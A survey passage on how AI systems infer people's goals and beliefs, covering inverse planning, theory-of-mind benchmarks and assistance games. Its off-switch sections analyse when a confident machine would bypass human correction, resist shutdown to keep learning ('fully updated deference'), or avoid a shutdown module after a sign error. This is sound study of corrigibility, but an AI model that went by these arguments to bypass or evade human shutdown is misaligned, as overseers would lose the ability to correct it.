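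Language models can suggest possible goals because their training text covers so many human activities. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn a description of a situation into rules and possible goals. A separate program then did the inverse planning. They tested this on variants of the keys-and-gems maze with new rules, such as a door that needs two keys. The combination matched people's judgements better than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, and better than a version in which the same language model wrote the rules and goals but then estimated the probabilities itself. Suggesting goals and weighing them against the evidence therefore seem to be separate skills, at least for the language model they used.

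### Predicting actions without a goal

We can predict some behaviour without knowing its purpose. A driver can expect a pedestrian at a crossing to wait for the green light without knowing where the pedestrian is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called ROTE. A language model writes many short Python programs that might produce someone's observed behaviour. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that predict the observed actions, and runs the best ones to predict what comes next.

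In one study, ten people acted out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a routine and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next action about as accurately as these observers. It also beat a neural network trained to copy behaviour, a language model that predicted actions directly, and a system that combined a language model with inverse planning. Across all the tests, its accuracy was up to 50% higher than that of the alternatives. Its programs were less accurate in new layouts, but they still carried over better than the other methods.

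The average doesn't show how much the results varied with the kind of behaviour. ROTE did better than people on repetitive routines, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting the actions of someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner, a task in which the next step depends on the goal. ROTE's small language model may partly explain this gap, and Jha and colleagues suggest that a stronger one could close it. But they tested only predictions of actions, so even a perfect score would not have shown that ROTE had inferred anyone's goal.

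### Recovering the intent of a demonstration

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) also uses programs as hypotheses, but its programs describe what the person is trying to achieve. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a chore. A vision-language model (a language model that can also process images) proposes intents, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores each intent by how sensible the demonstration would be if the person had that intent, and the vision-language model uses the scores to revise its proposals.

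The scoring depends on what the person could have done instead. If someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, their actions fit the goal of getting the mug onto the coaster. But most easy ways of doing that might tilt the mug, so the demonstration is evidence that keeping it upright was part of the goal. Similarly, a detour suggests an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available.

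The researchers tested the method on 35 simulated tasks, of which 25 were mainly spatial and 10 added conditions or counting. The table shows how often the robot did the right thing in a new scene, with and without the planner's scores.

| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
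| Including conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

The planner's scores helped most when there were several demonstrations to compare. People who watched the same demonstrations were also far from perfect at describing the intent. These simulations had no execution noise, so understanding the task was the main obstacle.

The results were different in the experiment with a real robot arm, where the robot was better at inferring what to do than at doing it. From a single demonstration, the method recovered the correct intent for three of four long tidying and sorting tasks, while every version without the planner's scores recovered none. Yet its plans for new scenes succeeded only 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three, mostly because the planner failed in cluttered scenes. The arm also missed or dropped objects when carrying out the plans. Four tasks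 are a small sample, and the intents were rules for arranging objects, which are much closer to the visible actions than someone's reason for wanting a tidy table.

### What the computation costs

Baker and colleagues regard inverse planning as much harder than planning, partly because the observer may have to search a very large space of explanations. Scoring even one explanation can take more work than acting on it. A robot that has to move a mug can stop once it finds one workable plan. But Zandonati and colleagues' method has to generate many workable plans to judge how typical someone else's way of moving the mug was. It generates them in parallel on graphics processors.

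An observer can save effort by watching only while it is useful. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), people played a treasure hunt in which they took a small penalty for watching a better-informed player and a larger one for exploring. On one map, they stopped watching after about four steps, once they could tell that the other player was heading for a treasure whose route would reveal nothing they needed. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed these penalties closely matched how long people watched (correlation 0.83).

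In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues used complexity theory to prove that all three versions of Baker and colleagues' observer are tractable, meaning that the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. Each step depends only on the current situation and a few goal variables, so an algorithm can work through the sequence without listing every possible history. The proof assumes the probability of each action under each goal is already known, so it doesn't include the computation for the planning needed to calculate those probabilities.

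Inferring goals becomes much harder if a person can pursue several at once. Someone in a kitchen might be baking, keeping a child busy and waiting for a delivery. With 20 goals that may each be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, and one action can serve several goals. Blokpoel and colleagues prove that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a goal-inference problem, where each unknown becomes a possible goal and each condition becomes an observed action that only certain combinations of goals can explain.

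Inferring goals stays hard even if each goal is only present or absent, and whether the observer sees very few actions or very many. It becomes tractable if the person has only a few goals at once, since the work grows steeply only with the number of goals, or if one combination of goals is far more probable than the rest. Everyday situations may often meet one of these conditions, which could help explain why people infer goals so quickly.

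These results suggest that an assistant will find it much easier to infer the goals of a person who does one thing at a time than those of a person whose every action serves several purposes. They don't prove that inferring goals is harder than carrying out steps, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and planning is also intractable in the worst case.

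## Inferring what a person believes

A cook walks to a cupboard that an assistant knows is empty. The walk makes sense only if the cook believes there is something in the cupboard, so to infer what the cook wants, the assistant has to work out what the cook thinks is there. Most of the observers in the previous section assume that the person knows the situation, so they would treat the walk as a random mistake.

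People's requests to AI agents can also be based on mistaken beliefs. The user whose retry module charged customers twice probably believed that any payment that timed out had failed. An agent that recognised this belief could have worked out that the user wanted each order paid for once.

Suppose the cook wants either sugar or tea, and believes that one is in the cupboard and the other in a drawer. The assistant has no idea which is which, but expects the cook to go where they think the item is 90% of the time. After the cook walks to the cupboard, the probabilities are:

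| | Believes the sugar is in the cupboard | Believes the tea is in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants sugar** | 45% | 5% |
| **Wants tea** | 5% | 45% |

The assistant can now infer that the goal and the belief probably match, but sugar and tea are still equally likely goals. If it had started 90% sure that the cook expected to find sugar in the cupboard, perhaps because the cook put it there yesterday, the same walk would have raised the probability that the cook wants sugar to 82%. That probability would be the same even if someone had since emptied the cupboard.

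An agent also can't easily separate how much the cook wants something from how likely the cook thinks they are to find it. A 90% chance of finding something worth 2 is as attractive as a 30% chance of finding something worth 6, so an agent that sees only one trip can't tell whether the cook wants the item a little and expects to find it, or wants it a lot but doubts it's there.

### The joint posterior

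Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, proposed a computational model that infers beliefs and desires together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the person sees. For a single action a, their formula is

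P(g, b₀, b₁, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, g, s)

Here g is the goal, s is the actual situation and o is what the person sees of it. The person's beliefs are b₀ before looking and b₁ afterwards. Each is a set of probabilities, which might include a 70% chance that the sugar is in the cupboard.

The last factor, P(b₀, g, s), is the prior. P(o | s) is the probability that the person sees o in situation s, given where they are standing and what blocks their view. P(b₁ | o, b₀) describes how seeing o changes their beliefs, which the model assumes happens by Bayes' rule. P(a | b₁, g) is the Boltzmann rule again, but the value of each action depends on what the person believes instead of what is true.

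The observer finds the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of every combination that includes it. For a longer sequence of actions, the observer repeats the seeing, updating and choosing at each step.

### The food-truck experiment

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested this model with animations of a student looking for lunch. The student can see a Korean food truck in a nearby parking spot. Another spot, behind a building, may contain a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 people who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appeared.

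The participants rated the student's desires and beliefs in 78 scenarios. The researchers left out five in which no rational student would have behaved that way. For the other 73, they compared people's ratings with those of the full model and three simpler ones:

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
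| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at judging both desires and beliefs. This is good evidence that people consider beliefs when they infer what someone wants. It is weaker evidence that such inferences are accurate, because the model was judged against other people's opinions and the student was a triangle on a screen.

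In a second experiment, participants knew which food the student preferred but couldn't see where three food carts were. They had to work out the locations from the student's path, allowing for some carts being closed. The full model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the simpler models. An assistant could learn about its surroundings in the same way. If someone who wants milk opens the fridge and closes it without taking anything, the fridge probably has no milk.

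### Asking a language model directly

The food-truck model needs a designer to specify the possible situations, beliefs and goals. The simplest way to avoid this is to give a language model a description of what happened and ask it what the person wants or believes.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. Some ask where a character thinks an object is after someone else has moved it, and others ask what one character thinks another believes. GPT-4o averaged 63% across the five sets, and 65% when asked to take the character's perspective. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best reasoning model tested, scored 74%.

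These models were worse at judging how likely each explanation was. When the researchers gave GPT-4o written captions of the food-truck animations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.30 for desires and 0.04 for beliefs. Gemini did better, at 0.58 and 0.60. Ying and colleagues gave o3 the images instead, and its correlations were 0.45 and 0.52.

### Building a model of the person

AutoToM uses a language model to construct a Bayesian model for each question. In one example, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk. A co-worker replaces it with almond milk while Noor is busy, and Noor then makes a cappuccino with it. The question is which milk Noor believes is in the jug. The system works as follows:

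1. The language model lists the situations, actions and statements in order.
2. It proposes the fewest hidden variables that could answer the question, starting with only the latest event.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and discards the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables. A program then combines them into a probability for each answer.
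5. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds another variable, such as a goal or something the person saw, or includes an earlier event. It then repeats the calculation.

For Noor, the first model gives each kind of milk a probability of 50%. After the adjustments, oat milk, the right answer, has a probability of 90%.

The system chooses between models by how certain their answers are, minus a penalty for each hidden variable. This keeps the calculation small, but a confident answer can be wrong. If the first model leaves out an important variable and still gives a confident answer, nothing prompts the system to try another. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes misses relevant variables.

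Using GPT-4o for the language work, AutoToM averaged 82% on the five question sets, 19 percentage points more than GPT-4o alone. Its food-truck ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs. The researchers also tested it in a simulated home, where a helper watched someone do a chore, such as setting the table, and tried to speed it up. When the helper used AutoToM to infer the goal, the chore went 27.7% faster than without help. The gain was 6.8% when it used GPT-4o alone and 6.3% when it guessed the goal at random.

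AutoToM still depends on the language model's probability estimates. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) try to improve such estimates. They train a small language model on 1,000 simulated household episodes and use it to correct a larger one. For example, if training has doubled the small model's probability for an action, the method also doubles the large model's probability for that action, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This avoids training the large model.

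### Learning without labels

Building a new model for each question is slow, which is a problem for a helper that has to keep up with a person. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model to give its best guesses immediately. Such training normally requires examples labelled with what people really wanted or believed, which are expensive to collect, but MindZero needs only records of what people did.

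The model reads the actions so far and writes several hypotheses m₁ to m_N about the person's mind, with probabilities q₁ to q_N. A separate evaluator estimates how likely the actions would be under each hypothesis and, in household tasks, how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. The model's training reward is

R = Σ qᵢ · [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to plausible hypotheses that explain the actions. The second is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads probability across several hypotheses. Together, they make the reward highest when the model's probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. If likelihood times prior is 0.03 for one hypothesis and 0.01 for another, those probabilities are 75% and 25%.

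The training still depends on assumptions about how people act. These come from a planner in a grid world and from a larger language model in the household tasks. If they are wrong, MindZero will learn to infer the wrong goals, as Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies. Without the priors, the model can get a high reward by inferring that the person wants every object in the house, since almost any action fits that goal.

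In the simulated home, a four-billion-parameter model made the work 19.1% faster after this training, compared with 2.3% before. Removing parts of the method reduced the gain:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without priors | 17.0% |
| With one hypothesis instead of several | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Keeping other possibilities open therefore seems to matter most. A helper that settles on one goal too early may fetch the wrong things.

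Twelve students then did four of the household tasks through a computer interface. The trained model sped them up by 19.7% on average, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger commercial model. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference.

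### Current test results

One widely used test, MMToM-QA, has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment. Its 600 questions are divided equally between beliefs and goals, and each has two possible answers. These results come from several papers:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 73.5% |
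| MindZero, three-billion-parameter model | 77.8% |
| Small model correcting a larger one | 81.3% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 83.0% |
| People | 93.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o was probably making a systematic mistake. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 date from late 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap with people.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 94% on one type of belief question but did worse on questions about goals. They suggest that belief questions depend more on general knowledge, while goal questions require more understanding of how people act in the particular environment.

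Results also vary between environments. MindZero's grid world asks which two coloured blocks someone wants to put together. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.7% of these questions correctly, but GPT-5.2 got only 50.7%, about the same as guessing. A four-billion-parameter model improved from 37.7% to 95.0% with MindZero's training. AutoToM scored only 47.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, which got 68.0% on its own, so adding a Bayesian model doesn't always help. (AutoToM worked from a text description, while Gemini saw the image.)

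### Answering questions and using the answers

A model may correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use this to predict or judge their behaviour. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM*, with stories such as one in which Mary picks up a can of crisps that, unknown to her, has gone mouldy. Models usually answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould. But when asked whether she would pay for the crisps or report the mould, they often predicted that she would report it. GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly in 49.5% of cases and correctly judged whether behaviour was reasonable in 15.3%.

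These scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7% when GPT-4o was reminded of its own answer about what the person knew and prompted to reason about the person's mental state. So the model could infer what the person knew, but didn't apply that inference without help. This matters because users rarely ask an assistant what it thinks they believe.

MindZero's tests show a similar gap between answering questions and helping. Gemini 3 Flash answered 68.0% of the grid-world questions correctly but gave no speedup as a helper in the same world. Its guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. Each question is asked at one moment and offers two possible answers, but a helper has to come up with the possible goals itself and decide at every step whether to commit to one. Part of the difficulty is therefore acting on an uncertain inference.

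The comparison between MindZero and the other models in this test was not entirely fair, because only MindZero's instructions included the fact that the simulated person always picks up the nearer block first. Gemini 3 Flash sped up the household work by 17.7%, which suggests that it can be a useful helper in some settings. GPT-5.2 sped it up by 9.4%, although the two models had answered similar shares of the household questions correctly.

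### Other ways to pass the tests

Critics argue that language models can pass theory-of-mind tests by recognising familiar stories. In a classic test, a bag contains popcorn but its label says chocolate, and someone who hasn't looked inside reads the label. The right answer is that this person expects chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered chocolate. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because a system that understood beliefs would not make them.

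The food-truck experiment is another reason for caution, because the program that used only movement cues matched people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, even though it had no representation of beliefs. It combined cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck, using weights fitted to people's answers. Its weakness became clear only when the researchers also looked at desires and the second experiment.

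Defenders reply that better tests can rule out many shortcuts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Kosinski paired each false-belief story with versions in which the person knew the truth, then added a reversed version of each. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-old children.

Changing the rules of a game also makes it harder to rely on remembered answers. Ying and colleagues used five versions of the keys-and-gems maze. In four, o3's ratings correlated with people's at 0.73 to 0.81, about as well as two halves of the human group agreed with each other. In the fifth, where one key could open several doors, the correlation was only 0.52. This suggests that o3 had a real but uneven ability to reason about what people were doing. An assistant needs to infer beliefs correctly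 even when the details change, though it doesn't need to infer them the way people do.

### Keeping a record of the developer

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to programming by pairing a coding agent with a second agent that models the developer. The second agent keeps full transcripts of past sessions, a summary of what the developer wanted and preferred in each, and an overall profile of the developer. When the coding agent asks for advice, the second agent reads the profile, looks up relevant sessions if necessary, and suggests what the developer probably wants. It updates its records after each session.

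To test the system, the researchers created 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Each profile came with 20 past sessions. The researchers combined the profiles with 500 real software problems and replaced the problem descriptions with vague requests. GPT-5 simulated the developers and could answer questions. Some simulated users were talkative, while others answered only the first question or refused to answer any after the work had started.

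With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the paired system solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) The difference was much smaller, 63.4% against 51.9%, on an existing benchmark with vague requests but no past sessions or individual profiles.

The researchers also gave the coding agent a search tool for the past sessions, without a second agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this reduced its success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a smaller test of 100 problems, a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent that did both the coding and the user modelling solved 27%. Access to the history alone therefore does not explain the gain, and dividing the work between two agents seems to matter.

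However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from understanding what the developer wanted. The paired system also had an extra model working on each problem, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test a second agent that gave general advice without a record of the user. When the coding model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3, the adviser was still Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the improvement may have come from consulting a different model.

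A problem counted as solved if the code passed tests from the original software project. These tests checked whether the code worked, not whether it followed the developer's preferences about things like comments or branch names, so knowing those preferences would rarely help the code pass. But the simulated developer had the full problem description and hints about the solution, so knowing how to get answers from the developer could help a lot. An agent that had learned to put its most important question first would get more of the missing information. This may explain much of the difference between 18.1% and 59.7%, although the researchers didn't test it separately.

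The past sessions were also tidier than real ones, because GPT-5 had rewritten them to fit each profile. This probably made the developers' habits easier to detect.

Zhou and colleagues then had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks in their normal work. Over 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions about what the developer wanted. The developers accepted 74.1% as they were and another 12.1% after changes. Suggestions did worse when the request was extremely vague, which is when a developer would most need the agent to infer the goal.

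This study had no control group and didn't measure whether the developers' work was better or faster. Almost any developer would accept some of the suggestions, such as keeping edits small. A fairer test of the records would show developers suggestions based on their own history alongside suggestions based on someone else's, without saying which were which.

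## Assistance games: helping without knowing the goal

Part of ToM-SWE's success may have come from getting better answers from the developer. Most of the methods described so far don't allow for this, because the machine only watches and the person acts as if nobody were there. An assistance game is a model in which the machine can help, ask or wait while it is still learning the goal, and the person can act in ways that make the goal clearer.

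### The definition

The game has a person H and a machine M. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities of the next state after each pair of actions, a discount γ, and a set Θ of possible goals. At the start, a goal θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees the result. At each step both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward r(s, a_H, a_M; θ). A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises

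E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step.

The machine's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, and inferring θ is useful only because it helps with that. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues contrast this with a robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own. If the person wants coffee, that robot would want coffee for itself, when it should make some for the person.

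*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier form of the idea, a first version of which Fern and colleagues produced in 2007. The assistant sees everything except the person's goal, such as which dish they are cooking or which folder they are looking for. The model treats the person as part of the environment, with a fixed policy for each goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player who can adapt to the machine and so can decide to teach it, which a person with a fixed policy cannot do.

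### Why a good demonstration may not be the best one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If they act as if they were alone, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each item instead, their own work is worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02, but the robot concludes that they value the two items equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

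Making one of each is the better choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). For other values of θ, the ordinary demonstration is also the best way to teach. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total reward only from 69 to about 69.3, so the example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal but gives no reason to think the loss is usually large.

The difference was clearer in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to infer which areas were valuable. In an expert demonstration, the person went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. In a teaching demonstration, the person also visited the second-best area. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot collected significantly more reward after the teaching demonstrations.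 No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

### Reading an action as a message

If people choose actions to inform the machine, it should interpret those actions as meant to inform it. Researchers call such a person pedagogic and such a machine pragmatic. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a small building task.

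A person and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants the wide shape.

A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone reasons as follows. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape will do so half the time. If the person places a block at the side, the probability of the wide shape is

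0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape cannot get it, however carefully they act. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third.

A pragmatic robot reasons two steps further. It expects a person who wants the tall shape and anticipates the first robot's response to start on top, because this leaves less room for a wrong response. It therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape. The person can now get either shape and loses nothing by signalling, since starting on top is as good a way to build the tall shape as starting at the side.

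Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning optimally solves the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational and reasons as the robot expects.

A person who ignores the robot would break that assumption. If they want the tall shape, they will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wide one. With the same 20% prior, it gets 40% of the shapes wrong, compared with 20% for the simpler robot. The case for the pragmatic robot is that people can learn to signal. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can start on top next time, but someone who wants the wide shape can't get it from the simpler robot,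 whatever they do.

### The off-switch argument

A machine that is uncertain about the goal also has a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct.

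- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action when it would do harm.

The machine does best by leaving the switch alone, so it needs no special rule about switches. Deferring is worthwhile because the person's decision carries information about the action. If the switch worked at random, letting the action through 60% of the time, deferring would have an expected value of 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

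People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6

which is still the best option. With these payoffs, the person would have to be wrong about 43% of the time before deferring became worthless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a person who never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. With a person who errs, the result depends on how confident the machine is:

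| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting immediately | Deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Above about 95%, the machine does better by bypassing a person who errs 10% of the time. This can be the right result. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

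A machine that is already confident its action will help often gains little by asking first. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant that can book a hotel worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. On these figures, asking becomes the worse choice if the assistant has a 1.3% chance of mishearing the answer, or if a small amount is subtracted for the user's time.

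Neth also questions whether a machine would always value new information. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected reward and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it, and exact updating is often computationally intractable.

### The objection from confidence

The most serious criticism is that a machine stops deferring once it is confident, even if its model is wrong, which is when the person most needs the switch. If the machine in the table estimates a 99% chance that the action is good when the true figure is 60%, it will act and get −2 on average, although deferring would have been worth 4.6.

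Once a machine has learned all it can from watching people, it has nothing to gain from deferring to their decisions. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that foresees this point may resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which directed it at Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. In the article's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips, so its uncertainty doesn't protect people.

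*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the value of the safe action or of shutting down, so nothing the person does can change the machine's decision. In 5% of all cases, the machine therefore takes the risky action when it is actually worth −50, which makes the average result negative whatever the person's strategy.

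Defenders reply that the fault is in the model, not in deference. If the machine considers the true goal possible and learns correctly, it becomes confident only when it has good reason to, and then acting without permission usually serves the person. They add that real machines will be far from certain about most goals for a long time, during which researchers can improve the models. The first reply is correct, but it assumes away much of the difficulty. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that a machine with a wrong model of human error can watch someone indefinitely and still infer the wrong goal.

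Carey suggests making shutdown depend on fewer assumptions. If a small separate module forces the machine to obey a shutdown command, the average result in the example rises to 0.9. But a machine with the reversed sign would still avoid situations in which the person could use the module, if it found a way. A good shutdown module would therefore have to leave the machine with no reason to avoid it, and Carey does not say how to do this.

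### When each side knows something

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. But an agent that has read a thousand files usually knows things the user doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that it can then be optimal for the agent not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete files for a user. Only the user knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

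| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **User has the old version** | 3 | −5 |
| **User has the new version** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the user does best by agreeing only on the new version, for an average value of 1. The pair can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code, where a mistake would do little harm, without asking.

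If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything the machine knows. But in some games, giving the person only a little more information makes the best assistant defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) proves a compatible result, that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, one of which is that the agent knows what the person has observed.

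### How hard the games are to solve

An assistance game is an ordinary planning problem if the machine knows the goal, but it can be much harder if the machine doesn't. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

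Fern and colleagues also studied an easier version, in which the assistant tries to prepare the person's next step, the person accepts only useful help, and useless help does no harm. A simple rule that looks one step ahead is close to optimal in this version. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, its expected loss is at most the entropy of the prior over goals. With 16 equally likely goals, that is at most four missed chances to help, on average.

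When the person is a player, the machine also has to consider how the person will respond to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the machine needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. The method also works with people who are not fully rational. In the larger games it made solvable, the person's best policy included teaching the machine.

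Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask how well two players can do if they have to learn to work together. In each round, the person sees a goal and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. Both then observe the reward. The paper compares their performance with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Even a small game with ten goals and five actions for each player has 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs.

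The paper's algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would earn, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The shortfall is on the order of T^(3/4), or √T if the players agree in advance on a code for the assistant's policies. The algorithms work because a new signal adds less when the players already have many useful ones, and efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

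No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that seem to need exhaustive search. If the assistant could see the goal, the players would only have to compare 25 pairs of actions in each round of the small game, so the difficulty comes entirely from the hidden goal.

This is one of the clearest formal results supporting the idea that inferring goals is harder than carrying out steps, but its scope is narrow. It concerns the worst case, in which players must invent a code out of actions that also affect the reward, whereas someone who can type "I want the tall one" already has a code. In another respect, the model makes the assistant's task too easy, because the assistant learns the reward after every round, while a real assistant often never finds out how satisfied the user was.

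### Partners who have never met a person

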